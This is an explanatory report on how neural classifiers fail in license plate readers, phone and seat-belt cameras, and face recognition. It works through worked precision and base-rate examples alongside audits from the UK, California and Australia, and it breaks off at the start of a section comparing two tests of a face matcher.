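# How neural classifiers fail in traffic monitoring, surveillance and drones

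## What are these classifiers and what do they decide?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. The ones that police forces, road authorities and drone operators use are mostly neural networks, which learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The input is usually an image, and the task is narrow, such as reading the characters on a license plate or detecting whether a driver is holding a phone, a face matches one on a police list, or a person is in a drone's path. In most systems, a person receives the result and decides what to do about it, but on a drone the result may control the steering directly.

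### Where they work

Traffic monitoring operates at the largest scale. The UK police's automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) network collects more than 100 million reads a day from 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, according to its data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025). Other roadside cameras photograph drivers through the windscreen, and a neural network checks the pictures for phones and unfastened seat belts.

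In surveillance, the input is a face or an object in a public place. Live facial recognition compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of faces that the police are searching for. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reported that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces this way in 2025, and Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* gave a figure of 1.7 million for the first four months of 2026. Retrospective facial recognition starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a doorbell camera, and searches a photo archive for similar faces. Some public buildings also use neural networks to search camera footage for guns.

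Drones carry networks that detect people, vehicles, wires and landing spots from the air, for jobs ranging from searching for lost hikers to choosing military targets. At 30 frames a second, a drone's camera sends the network 108,000 images in an hour of flight, far more than anyone could check one by one.

### How a network learns to give scores

To a computer, a color photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and hands them on. At the end comes one raw number for each category, and a standard formula turns the raw numbers $z$ into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

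$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a phone classifier produces a raw 2 for "phone" and 0 for "no phone". The scores come out at 0.88 and 0.12.

Before training, the network's weights are random, and so are its scores. Training requires many images that people have labelled with the correct category. For each image, the training program computes a penalty, commonly $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the score that the network gave to the correct category. In the earlier example, the penalty is about 0.13 if the driver was holding a phone and about 2.13 if not. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to the next batch of images, repeating this many thousands of times.

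Labelling the training photographs takes a lot of work. YOLOv8, a widely used network for finding objects, learned from COCO, a public photo collection. COCO's training set has 64,115 photographs with people in them, in which annotators marked 262,465 separate people (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*).

A network learns only from its training images, so it can do badly on whatever they lacked. Engineers call a mismatch between the training images and those the network later sees distribution shift. The UK interior ministry's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) gives the example of a system that may misidentify Black people more often because its developers used too few pictures of them. A score of 0.9 also looks like a 90 percent chance of being right, but training doesn't guarantee that. A network's calibration is how closely its scores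 match its actual chance of being right.

Someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system sends an alert. A lower threshold reduces false negatives (missed targets) but increases false positives (alerts when no target is present). A higher threshold does the opposite, and no threshold eliminates both kinds of error. The guide leaves the choice of threshold to the police who run the system, and they have to weigh their duty to treat people equally when they make it.

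### Classifiers, detectors and matchers

In the strict sense, a classifier gives one answer for a whole image, such as whether it shows a phone. A detector also locates objects, returning a list of boxes, each with a category and a score. The list may contain twenty boxes or none. Testers usually judge a box by comparing it with one drawn by a human annotator. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and commonly count a result of 0.5 or more as a hit.

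An empty list looks the same whether the road is clear or the detector has missed a pedestrian, and there is no low score to alert an operator. Zimmermann and colleagues call such misses silent failures. They are not rare. With the score threshold at 0.5, YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the 10,777 people whom annotators had marked in the test photographs. Many of those people are tiny or half hidden, so the figure is a poor guide to how the detector would perform with a well-placed camera, but it gives an idea of how much a good detector can miss.

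Face matching has three steps, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology. The software finds a face in the image, converts its features into a list of numbers called a template, and scores how similar that template is to each stored one. Some live police systems disregard scores below 0.6. A score of 0.6 is a degree of resemblance on the software's own scale, not a 60 percent chance that the two faces belong to the same person. Because the network has learned to compare faces in general, the police can add someone to the watchlist using a photograph, without retraining the network.

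In a license plate reader, a detector finds the plate, a classifier reads the characters, and an ordinary text search checks the result against a list. People in the field often call all of these "classifiers."

All of these classifiers are task-specific. Developers train each network for one job, and it can give only the answers that job allows. A general-purpose model, such as the ones behind chatbots, accepts a photograph together with almost any question about it. Foundation models fall between the two. One example is DINO, which Zimmermann and colleagues use to check YOLOv8. It learned from images without human labels and produces a general description of a picture that other programs can use. Task-specific networks are often small and fast enough to run inside a camera or on a drone, but they have no separate answer for unexpected objects. A classifier with only the categories "phone"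 and "no phone" must assign a hairbrush to one of them.

### From the camera to the roadside

When a car passes a fixed police plate reader in England, an error can occur at any stage of the process that follows, and the stages fail in different ways.

Dirt, glare or a steep angle can spoil the camera's image before a neural network processes it. The *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) require a fixed system to capture 98 percent of the plates that a person could see from the camera's position. The requirement is 85 percent for security cameras that also read plates and 80 percent for readers in moving police cars.

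Then the network reads the characters. The same standards require a correct reading of 95 percent of captured plates. Combined with the capture requirement, this means a fixed system can comply by correctly recording 93 percent of visible plates, and a system in a moving car by correctly recording 76 percent. A misread can let a wanted car through or assign its plate number to an innocent car. Drivers can also cause misreads deliberately by altering their plates. Many plate readers give each read a confidence score, and a badly chosen threshold will accept doubtful reads or discard good ones.

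The list lookup involves no neural network, and it can produce a wrong alert even when the plate is read correctly. If a stolen car has been returned but nobody has updated the list, the system will flag the owner. The UK standards therefore require each force to review its lists at least every 28 days. Lists of faces can also be faulty. According to FutureScot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*, a software fault left a "sizeable portion" of Scottish custody photographs too small and too compressed for the UK's national face search. Police who use that search to look for one of those people will not find them, however good the matcher is.

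The next step is human review, in which a person checks the alert before anyone acts on it. A fixed plate reader must raise an alarm within four seconds of reading a plate, and police-owned cameras must store a close-up of the plate so that staff can compare it with the text. This comparison will expose a misread but not an outdated list entry, because the text and picture still match when only the list is wrong.

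In the UK, a trained operator and the investigating officer each review retrospective face searches. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account. The inspectors also found that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, so errors arose at the first stage as well as the last.

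Human review is also limited when people see only a system's alerts. They can reject false positives but can't catch false negatives, which never reach them. NRMA's *Mobile phone detection cameras* describes such a system in New South Wales, Australia, where software discards the images it classes as innocent and authorized staff look at the rest.

The last stage is the action: a fine, a traffic stop, an arrest, a change of course.

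### What makes an error safety-critical

That last stage determines whether a use is safety-critical, meaning that an error can injure someone, deprive them of their liberty or leave a hazard unnoticed. If a parking garage's plate reader misreads a plate, the result is an argument about a fee. If police get the same misread from the same plate reader, officers with drawn guns can end up surrounding a family in a car they believe is stolen.

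False positives and false negatives both count as failures. A false positive from a face search can lead police to detain an innocent person, and POST links the UK's retrospective system to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. A false negative matters more where the classifier is meant to detect danger, such as a worker behind a reversing machine or a cable in front of a drone.

Governments also use the word "critical" in another sense. The UK designates its Police National Database as critical national infrastructure, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's face search. Police run about 25,000 face searches a month against the database's roughly 19 million custody photographs. The designation covers the database, which the country's police forces depend on, and does not measure how often the face search is wrong.

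### Counting the errors

Every case a classifier handles has one of four outcomes. The invented counts below are for a camera that photographs 10,000 drivers, 100 of whom are holding a phone.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Not holding a phone | 60 (false positives) | 9,840 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

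Three ratios summarize the table:

- The **true positive rate** is the share of real targets that the system catches: 90 of 100, or 90 percent.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of non-targets that set off an alert: 60 of 9,900, or 0.6 percent.
- **Precision** is the share of alerts that are correct: 90 of 150, or 60 percent.

With a higher threshold, the camera might catch 75 phone users and wrongly flag 20 other drivers. Precision would rise to 79 percent and the true positive rate would fall to 75 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful it is to miss a phone user compared with wrongly accusing a driver.

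The three ratios require different evidence and can give very different impressions of one system, so it matters which one an official quotes. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live face alerts in 2024–25 were correct, a precision of 99.5 percent. The police could calculate this from their own records by following up each alert. They cannot calculate the true positive rate from the same records, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert. Measuring that rate requires a trial in which testers know who is on the list. The National Physical Laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the algorithm in 2023 and, according to the Home Office guide, put the chance of recognizing a listed person at 89 percent.

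Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common the target is among everything that passes the camera. This is because precision is calculated from both rows of the table, targets and non-targets, while the other two ratios each use only one. In the invented table, one driver in 100 was holding a phone. The real cameras in New South Wales caught about one in 1,200 in 2025, the state's transport secretary told Shepparton News.

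## Why can an accurate license plate reader give mostly false alarms?

The Roseville Police Department in California uses roadside plate readers from Flock Safety, the leading American supplier. The department reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, and found that the software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent. The other 416 were correct matches, a precision of 29 percent. None of the misreads led to a stop, because officers there must check the plate themselves first.

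The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Flock blamed an unusual setup. Roseville had asked for pictures of only the backs of cars, to avoid photographing faces, and its cameras were older models, higher up and farther from the traffic than Flock recommends. Flock also said performance had since improved significantly, which the police department disputed. In April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong, according to *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, an analysis by the public relations firm Red Banyan. That figure supports the police, but a single week is a small sample.

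The 71 percent misread rate in Techdirt's headline applies to the alerts the police checked, not to all the plates that went past. Most reads never cause an alert. Even a reader that gets nearly every plate right can be wrong in most of its alerts if very few of the passing cars are on the list.

### From reads to alerts

Four numbers determine the precision of a plate reader's alerts:

- $p$ is the share of passing cars that are on the list.
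- $t$ is the share of listed cars whose plates the system reads correctly.
- $m$ is the share of all other cars whose plates it misreads.
- $h$ is the chance that a misread plate happens to match one on the list.

Out of $N$ passing cars, $pN$ are on the list, and the system reads $ptN$ of those correctly. These are the true alerts. The other $(1-p)N$ cars should cause no alert. The system misreads $(1-p)mN$ of them, but most misreads match nothing on the list and nobody hears about them. Only $(1-p)mhN$ turn into false alerts. When these counts go into the ratio for precision, $N$ cancels out:

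$$\text{precision} = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)mh}$$

Suppose a city's cameras make 10 million reads. One car in 100,000 is on the list, the system reads 96 percent of plates correctly, and one misread in 1,700 matches a listed plate. (These inputs are invented to give the same precision as Roseville's.) The system reads 96 of the 100 listed cars correctly. It misreads about 400,000 of the others, and about 235 of those match the list. The police get 331 alerts, of which 96, or 29 percent, are correct.

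This reader is 96 percent accurate, but 71 percent of its alerts are wrong. Accuracy is measured over all 10 million reads, while the 71 percent is a share of only 331 alerts. A false alert happens only once in about 42,500 reads, but a true alert is even rarer, at one in about 104,000.

The assumed rate of one match in 1,700 misreads is plausible. California's usual plate has one digit, three letters and three more digits, which allows about 176 million combinations. If misreads were spread randomly across those combinations, about one in 1,760 would match a plate on a list of 100,000.

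### Which number matters most

The table changes one thing at a time in the invented city and leaves the rest as it was.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 235 | 29% |
| One car in 10,000 is on the list | 960 | 235 | 80% |
| One car in a million is on the list | 10 | 235 | 4% |
| 98% of reads are correct | 98 | 118 | 45% |
| 93% of reads are correct | 93 | 412 | 18% |
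| 75% of reads are correct | 75 | 1,471 | 5% |
| One misread in 17,000 matches the list | 96 | 24 | 80% |
| Perfect on listed cars, still misreads 4% of others | 100 | 235 | 30% |

The last row shows that $t$ matters little by itself, since reading every wanted car correctly adds only four true alerts. The misread rate $m$ matters much more, because it applies to the millions of cars that nobody is looking for. Going from 96 to 98 percent accuracy halves the misreads and so halves the false alerts. Reaching 90 percent precision this way would be hard, because the system could misread only about one plate in 530.

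A police force can also raise the confidence threshold. Suppose this removes three quarters of the misreads and a tenth of the correct reads. Precision roughly doubles, to about 60 percent, but the system now misses 14 of the 100 listed cars instead of 4.

The length of the list affects both $p$ and $h$. If a force adds cars that often drive past its cameras, both rise together and precision hardly changes. Adding cars stolen at the other end of the country raises $h$ but barely changes $p$, so precision falls. Some officers add to the false alarms by entering several variants of one plate to allow for misreads, according to *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). Each variant may catch the wanted car when the camera misreads its plate, but it may also be the real plate of somebody else's car. The report is from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that represents residents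 suing two cities over their plate readers.

Requiring the car's make and color to match too would lower $h$, possibly by a lot, but this only works if the system recognizes cars reliably. Techdirt reports that IPVM, a research firm that tests security equipment, tried Flock's readers in 2021 and found that they regularly got the type and make of cars wrong. Such errors would make the extra check throw out some true alerts.

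### What real base rates look like

Police forces rarely publish $p$, but they do publish the share of reads that match a list, which includes false matches. LAist reported that many California departments get about one match in 500 reads, and Beverly Hills about one in 5,000. Los Angeles police had stored more than 320 million plate images by 2020, and CBS News reported that 400,000 of them, or one in 800, had matched a list. The California State Auditor (2020) reported that 99.9 percent of the stored images were unrelated to the city's criminal investigations. The share of passing cars that are wanted for something serious is probably well below these match rates, since some matches are misreads and some lists include minor matters.

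Some plate readers were already giving mostly false alerts before Flock was founded in 2017. In Menlo Park, another California city, plate readers made 263,430 reads over three months in 2014 and produced 141 matches. Operators reviewed the matches and judged the "vast majority" to be false reads, according to Privacy SOS's *Police captured a quarter million license plate records*. The city's report described one case that the readers had helped to solve, in which a stolen car was recovered. The readers gave very roughly one false alert per 2,000 reads, about twenty times the rate in the invented city.

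Precision alone therefore can't show how good a reader is. Red Banyan gives a different made-up example, in which one car in 1,000 is wanted and one in 400 of the rest sets off a false alert. Again 71 percent of alerts are wrong, but this reader is about a hundred times more likely than the one above to raise a false alert on an innocent car. Roseville's result could have come from either kind of reader, and the department's statement does not give the total number of reads, which is needed to tell which.

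The low base rate means that even a decent reader could produce Roseville's numbers, but there are other signs that Roseville's cameras performed badly. According to Techdirt, in at least two cases a suspect's car drove through the network and the cameras didn't get a usable picture of its plate. Internal emails described in Carscoops include complaints of "blatant misreads", and a Flock product manager replied that he was writing code to detect missed cars automatically.

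### What the vendor's accuracy figures measure

Flock's best-known claim is that its cameras read more than 96 percent of characters correctly in optimal conditions. But if a plate has seven characters and the errors are independent, the chance of reading the whole plate correctly is $0.96^7$, or about 75 percent, as Red Banyan points out. About one plate in four would then contain a mistake, which lowers the precision in the table above from 29 percent to 5 percent.

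But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a blurred or dirty plate tends to make several characters hard to read at once. A reader that gets 96 percent of characters right could get anywhere from 72 percent of plates entirely right, if no plate has more than one wrong character, to 96 percent, if every misread plate has all its characters wrong.

Flock has claimed to capture 93 of every 100 passing plates accurately, according to the Institute for Justice. That figure is inside the range, so it need not conflict with the 96 percent, though Red Banyan thinks it appears to. The institute multiplies the remaining 7 percent by Flock's 20 billion reads a month and gets well over a billion inaccurate reads. Some of that 7 percent may be plates the camera never captured, and most actual misreads match no list, so there would be far fewer false alerts.

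Flock also reports 98 percent accuracy at detecting plates and 97 percent at identifying the issuing state. The company has put its overall accuracy anywhere from 93 to 99 percent at various times, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. Red Banyan notes that Flock has not published the method behind its figures.

Flock states on its website that nine in a million alerts are flagged as inaccurate, a figure that Security Management's *Clocking Flock* could not verify. At that rate, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce the 1,011 misreads that Roseville found among 1,427 alerts. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Flock's figure includes only errors that someone reports, and an officer who sees that the picture doesn't match the text may simply drive on.

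Outside tests could settle some of this, but few exist. After its 2021 test, IPVM said that Flock had blocked it from buying more cameras. IPVM later asked whether Flock would allow a joint test and got no response. Flock Safety's buyer's guide recommends a trial with separate checks by day and night, in bad weather and glare, at different speeds and on different types of plate. The most useful addition for a police force would be to count wrong alerts, as Roseville did, and to record the total number of reads.

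### How a reader gets a plate wrong

In a sharp picture of a 9, the network gives 9 by far the highest score. Blur or dirt can fill the gap at the lower left, and then 8 may score higher. In Roseville, the cameras read 9 as 8, 3 as 2 and 1 as 4, and confused N with V. The Institute for Justice also lists 0 and O, and 2 and 7, as common mix-ups. TechSpot notes that trees and plate frames can hide part of a character. When a camera in Roseville caught only part of a plate, the software apparently guessed the rest instead of discarding the read.

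The type of camera matters too. Jon Polly, a security consultant, told Security Management that specialized plate cameras can work at up to 200 miles per hour. Flock uses a camera closer to an ordinary surveillance camera, which in his view depends heavily on light and weather and can't read fast traffic accurately. He would expect to find one at a neighborhood entrance, where cars are slow, and not on an interstate.

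This kind of misread can happen to the same car repeatedly. The cameras misread a 9 as an 8 on one Roseville resident's plate at least six times, and each time the result matched a wanted car's plate. The 1,011 misreads in Roseville therefore involved fewer than 1,011 cars. The $h$ in the formula is an average over all misreads, but the chance that a given misread matches the list is practically zero for most drivers and close to one for a few.

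A plate reader also has to identify the state that issued the plate, because two states can issue the same number. If it gets the state wrong, it can match a correctly read number to somebody else's car. In IPVM's 2021 test, Flock got the state wrong in about 10 percent of reads, while Flock's own figure implies 3 percent.

According to Red Banyan, Rhode Island and Massachusetts give the same number to different types of plate, such as one for a car and one for a trailer, so a reader that gets both the number and the state right may still flag the wrong vehicle. That can't explain the errors in Roseville, where the police compared the pictures with the text and found misread characters.

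A different failure led police in Minnesota to detain a motoring journalist in 2026. He was test-driving a car with the New Jersey plate 34 10 DTM. Someone had reported a similar plate, 34 03 DTM, stolen in Los Angeles. The middle digits on these plates are small, and the police entered the stolen number as just 34 DTM, so Flock's cameras flagged the journalist's car. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) quotes his account that the software had failed to register the small digits. Flock replied that it would have sent the alert even if the digits had been full size. Police often have only part of a plate number, so the system is set to report any plate containing the listed characters, and officers are supposed to compare the plate with the list entry.

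That entry was missing two digits, so it could match a hundred different plates. Four other cars from the same series set off alerts in Minnesota that week. Partial entries create false alerts even when the reader makes no mistakes. The formula leaves these out because it assumes that a car not on the list can cause an alert only through a misread.

### When the plate is right and the list is wrong

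The formula also assumes that every car on the list belongs there, which is not always true. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) reports 161 cases from August and September 2025 in which officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but further investigation showed that the car was not stolen. In those two months, the city's plate readers made 210,568,103 reads, and alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen cars.

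Press accounts changed this finding in two ways. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* reported that police had pulled over 161 people, but the inspector general counted 161 alerts and did not report how many led to a stop. Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* blamed Flock's cameras, but the audit's outcomes come only from cameras inside police cars, made by another company, Axon. Those cameras had read the plates correctly.

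Red Banyan reports 161 false alerts out of 498, about one in three. The audit doesn't give that total, which is the sum of the 161 false alerts and the 337 recoveries. It leaves out nearly all of the roughly 50,180 alerts that the Axon cameras produced on 5,911 different plates. For 4,575 alerts the recorded outcome was "no action taken", which the software also enters when an officer selects nothing. Another 1,182 had outcomes that did not match what had happened, often because several police cars had responded to the same incident. The inspector general warned that the data were not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did. The audit also doesn't count misreads, so nobody can use it to compare the two kinds of error in Los Angeles.

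The 161 cases do show that list errors are a regular problem, and better cameras would not reduce them. Suppose a fifth of the listed cars in the invented city are no longer wanted. Then only about 77 of the 96 alerts that looked correct concern a car the police should be looking for, and precision drops from 29 to 23 percent. Even if the system never misread a plate, its precision could not get above 80 percent.

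How long a wrong entry stays listed depends on who made it. Entries that Los Angeles officers add to their own list by hand expire after three days. In the state's database, a car stays listed until the agency that entered it removes it, and the county sheriff's entries don't expire automatically either. In a response quoted by 404 Media, the Los Angeles police said the errors generally came from delays outside their control, such as another jurisdiction or the car's owner being slow to clear a plate after the car was found.

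## How often do cameras that check phones and seat belts get it wrong?

Phone and seat-belt cameras use a classifier that judges from the photograph alone whether someone in the car seems to be breaking the law. Most of its alerts are wrong. In the Australian state of Victoria, only about 4 percent of the images that the software flags lead to a fine. The other 96 percent do little harm, because people check the images before any fine goes out. It is much harder to find out how many fines those people approve by mistake.

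### From photograph to fine

The cameras look down through the windscreen from a pole, a gantry or a trailer, and an infrared flash lets them also work at night and in bad weather. Collis (2026) reports in *AI Enforcement Cameras Lead to Over $100 Million in Fines* that the software in New South Wales usually deletes rejected images within an hour.

Two state auditors have published counts for each stage from the software's first check to the fine. The table combines figures from the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) and the Victorian Auditor-General's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

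| | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked by the classifier | 208.4 million assessments | 31.4 million vehicles |
| Alerts sent to human review | 2.7 million | about 4.6 million |
| Passed on for a decision on a fine | 137,000 | about 220,000 |
| Fines | 114,000 | 188,493 |
| Share of alerts that led to a fine | 4.2% | about 4% |

The states' figures in the first row are not comparable because Queensland can count a phone check and a belt check of the same photograph as two assessments.

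Precision is low partly because offenders are rare, as wanted cars are among those scanned by plate readers. The threshold for flagging a car must also be low, since the software in Victoria sends reviewers an image of roughly one in seven of the cars that are not fined. That rate would be intolerable if each alert meant a traffic stop, but here an alert mostly takes up staff time. The Queensland auditor explains that the large number of reviews lets people check more of the classifier's decisions while its accuracy improves.

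Reviewers reject some alerts because the image is too unclear to serve as evidence, so a rejected alert is not always a classifier error. In Victoria, an employee of the contractor, Jenoptik, makes a first check, and a team leader confirms that the camera was in the right place. Two more employees then judge the image independently. The police, who make the final decision, still reject about one in seven of the cases they receive. In Queensland, two people at the state revenue office review each case the contractor has approved, and they reject about one in six.

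### Wallets, hair and phone mounts

Cameras can mistake other small, dark, rectangular objects for phones. In *Lawyer warns AI traffic camera errors on the rise* (Varcoe, 2026), criminal lawyer Avinash Singh says his firm's recent cases involved wallets, glasses cases and battery packs. Singh calls the cameras "notoriously unreliable" at detecting phones, but a lawyer who defends drivers mostly hears from people who think their fine is wrong. Jenoptik itself gave the Victorian auditors a picture of a wallet as an example of an object that could be mistaken for a phone.

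Reviewers can make the same mistake as the software. Varcoe describes a driver in New South Wales who was fined about $400 (all fines here are in Australian dollars) for holding a phone, when he was actually holding a sunglasses case. The state dropped the fine after he sent photographs of the case.

To detect seat belt offences, a classifier has to judge whether a belt is worn correctly, not just whether it is worn. Cameras in New South Wales detected 126,728 alleged belt offences in the year to June 2025, and 88 percent were for belts worn incorrectly, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026), which relays an NRMA report. The classifier has to trace the belt across the body to identify these offences. Infrared pictures have no color, so a gray belt can be hard to distinguish from a shirt of a different color.

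Hair can hide a belt too. A driver fined $423 wrote in Narromine News that one night-time photograph showed no belt, while another, taken within seconds, suggested it might run under the armpit. After raising the contrast, the driver concluded that hair was covering the shoulder strap. This is the driver's own reading of the pictures, but a reviewer's decision could depend on which of the two they relied on.

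Sometimes the classifier correctly detects a phone, but no offence is proven. *Aussies using AI loophole to beat huge fines* (McCowen, 2026) describes a driver near Byron Bay who was fined $410 although the phone was in a cradle on the steering wheel. The judge accepted that the prosecution could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the driver was touching the phone, and that it was in a mount in any case. New South Wales lets fully licensed drivers use a mounted phone for calls, music and navigation, but bans learners and provisional drivers from using one at all, so whether a photograph shows an offence can depend on the driver's licence.

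### What the press figures count

McCowen also reports that New South Wales scrapped 8,569 phone fines in 2024, about 5.5 percent of the total, because the technology had wrongly flagged drivers. McCowen gives no source for this claim. Less than three months earlier, Collis had written for the same news site that the state had not released data on how many camera fines it later withdrew. Even if the count is right, some of these drivers may really have been holding a phone, because the state can also cancel a fine or replace it with a caution due to a driver's special circumstances.

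The other New South Wales figure, 15 percent of 85,328 seat-belt cases, is the share that reviewers rejected before anyone received a fine, not the share of fines later withdrawn. Collis takes it from parliamentary data, in which 85,328 potential offences led to 72,104 fines, a difference of 15.5 percent.

Collis assigns those counts to the first year of enforcement, but they probably cover only part of it, because the cameras produced more than 126,000 belt fines that year. The 85,328 cases are also unlikely to be the classifier's raw output, since 84 percent of them led to fines, about twenty times the share of alerts that did so in Victoria or Queensland. That 84 percent is close to the 83 percent of cases that pass the final review in Queensland, which suggests that the New South Wales cases had also passed an earlier human check.

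Western Australia issued more than 53,000 seat belt fines between October 2025 and April 2026, and 3,381 drivers challenged theirs, according to 4X4 Australia's *Heavy-handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals*. The transport department withdrew 2,043 fines, worth about $1.1 million. That is 60 percent of those challenged but less than 4 percent of all those issued. WhichCar reported that by September 2026, drivers had overturned about 5,700 of more than 81,000 fines, or 7 percent.

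Many of the withdrawn fines were based on accurate photographs. In Western Australia, the driver is fined when a passenger isn't wearing a seat belt properly, and police had trouble proving that drivers knew. Some parents said that a child had briefly put the sash under one arm. The police commissioner said that prosecutors were dropping cases in which drivers had "reasonable defences". Other fines were withdrawn because drivers had received several and complained that they'd had no time to change their behavior in between, according to McCowen (2026), in *Shock $1m+ in AI Aussie fines overturned*.

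### Why withdrawn fines are a poor measure

A classifier error leads to a withdrawn fine only if every reviewer misses the error and the driver then contests the fine successfully. Many drivers won't contest a fine. The Narromine News writer lives in Canberra and would have had to fight the fine in an interstate court. Singh says that a request for review in New South Wales usually succeeds only if the driver has had a clean record for ten years.

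The share of fines withdrawn depends on how easy it is to appeal, as well as on how many fines are wrong. In an invented example, a state issues 100,000 fines, of which 5,000 are wrong. If one in five of the wrongly fined drivers contests and 60 percent of those succeed, the state withdraws 600 fines, or 0.6 percent. If the state makes appeals easier and half of them contest and 90 percent succeed, it withdraws 2,250, or 2.25 percent, although the cameras and reviewers have not changed. The 60 percent success rate for challenges in Western Australia can't be applied to all fines, because drivers with a good defence are more likely to challenge.

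Withdrawn fines also don't measure missed offences, because a driver whom the classifier overlooks has no fine to contest. Victoria's rules require the operator to delete images within 24 hours if the software rejects them. This protects the privacy of millions of innocent people, but it also destroys the evidence of missed offences.

To measure the false negative rate, someone has to save a random sample of rejected images before they are deleted and check them by hand. The sample must be large, because even if the Victorian software missed one offender in five, 10,000 rejected images would contain only about 18 missed offenders. The state's justice department retrieves images from the cameras to test the software's accuracy and is allowed to keep them for up to six months. The auditors found that it had kept some for longer.

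### When the classifier is not at fault

Cameras on New York City buses wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*. More than 870 of them were in legal parking spots. The others should not have been fined because their route was still in a warning period. The MTA, which runs the buses, attributed the errors to the settings for the curb map and the warning dates. The cameras had detected real vehicles, but the system applied the wrong rules to them.

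The city says a person reviews every one of the more than 40,000 violations its automated cameras produce each day. It would not explain how the reviewers had missed these errors. One driver said the photograph on his ticket showed his car outside the bus lane. The MTA reversed all the tickets and refunded drivers who had paid. By October 2026, the program covered 76 routes, according to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*.

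England's variable-limit speed cameras had a timing fault that did not involve judging images. On some motorways and major roads, electronic signs change the speed limit, and after an upgrade that began in 2019 the cameras sometimes registered the change late. If the limit rose from 40 to 50 miles per hour, a driver who sped up to 50 could set off a camera still enforcing 40, as Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025) explains.

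National Highways, the company that runs the roads, found about 2,650 such errors since 2021 among roughly 6 million camera activations, according to Lightwood's ministerial statement, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*. That is fewer than one in 2,000. But police chiefs told forces to cancel pending cases whether or not the fault had affected them, and tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled.

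National Highways first heard of a problem in January 2025 but did not have its supplier stop sending the data to police until October. An independent review counted ten missed opportunities to act sooner (Ames, 2026, *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*). Further testing found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. In November 2026 the Home Office revoked its approval of the camera model, which put 154 speed cameras out of use (Jervis, 2026, *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*).

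In the Australian Capital Territory, a mistake in a legal document put about 13,000 seat-belt fines in doubt. The territory began issuing the fines in November 2025, but the instrument that authorized the cameras did not include the word "seatbelt", which officials noticed in 2026. Drivers had already paid about 6,500 of the fines, and the government regards those as settled. It has since corrected the document and is considering a law to validate the earlier fines, 4X4 Australia reported. Courts upheld all 20 seat-belt fines that drivers had contested, according to WhichCar. If the government withdrew the unsettled fines, the withdrawal rate would rise sharply because of the legal mistake, not because of errors in the photographs.

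### Do the cameras make roads safer?

Seat belts save lives. In New South Wales, 34 people died on the roads in 2024 while not wearing one, according to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*. The evidence that the new cameras have saved lives is much weaker, though Western Australia's road safety minister has "no doubt" that they have.

In Victoria, the share of road users whom the program recorded breaking the phone and belt laws fell by about a third, from 0.69 percent in mid-2023 to 0.47 percent two years later. In its business case, the state had expected offences to halve roughly every year, which would have cut the share to about 0.17 percent. Some of the drop may not reflect a change in behavior. The justice department could not be certain which version of the software the cameras were running from March 2024, and a version that missed more offences would also lower the recorded rate.

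Surveys show no improvement in drivers' behavior. About 52 percent of Victorian respondents admitted using a phone while driving in both 2022 and 2024, and the share of drivers who reported wearing a belt improperly rose from 2.2 to 3.0 percent. Road deaths rose from 266 in the year before full enforcement to 295 in 2024–25, though VAGO warns that other causes may explain this. The department did not collect figures on crashes linked to phones or belts before the program began, so it has no baseline.

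An outside evaluator has found that the cameras catch large numbers of offenders, but that a camera fine changes an offender's behavior less than a fine from a police officer or a court appearance. Its findings on crashes, injuries and deaths are due in May 2027.

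## How well do face and weapon recognition work in public places?

Missed targets are easier to count for face matchers than for phone-detection cameras, because testers can put volunteers on a watchlist, send them past a camera and count how many the matcher recognizes. Two teams did this with the matcher that Essex Police, a force east of London, uses to scan crowds. One found that it recognized 89 percent of the people on the list, and the other found that it recognized about half.

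### Two tests of the same matcher

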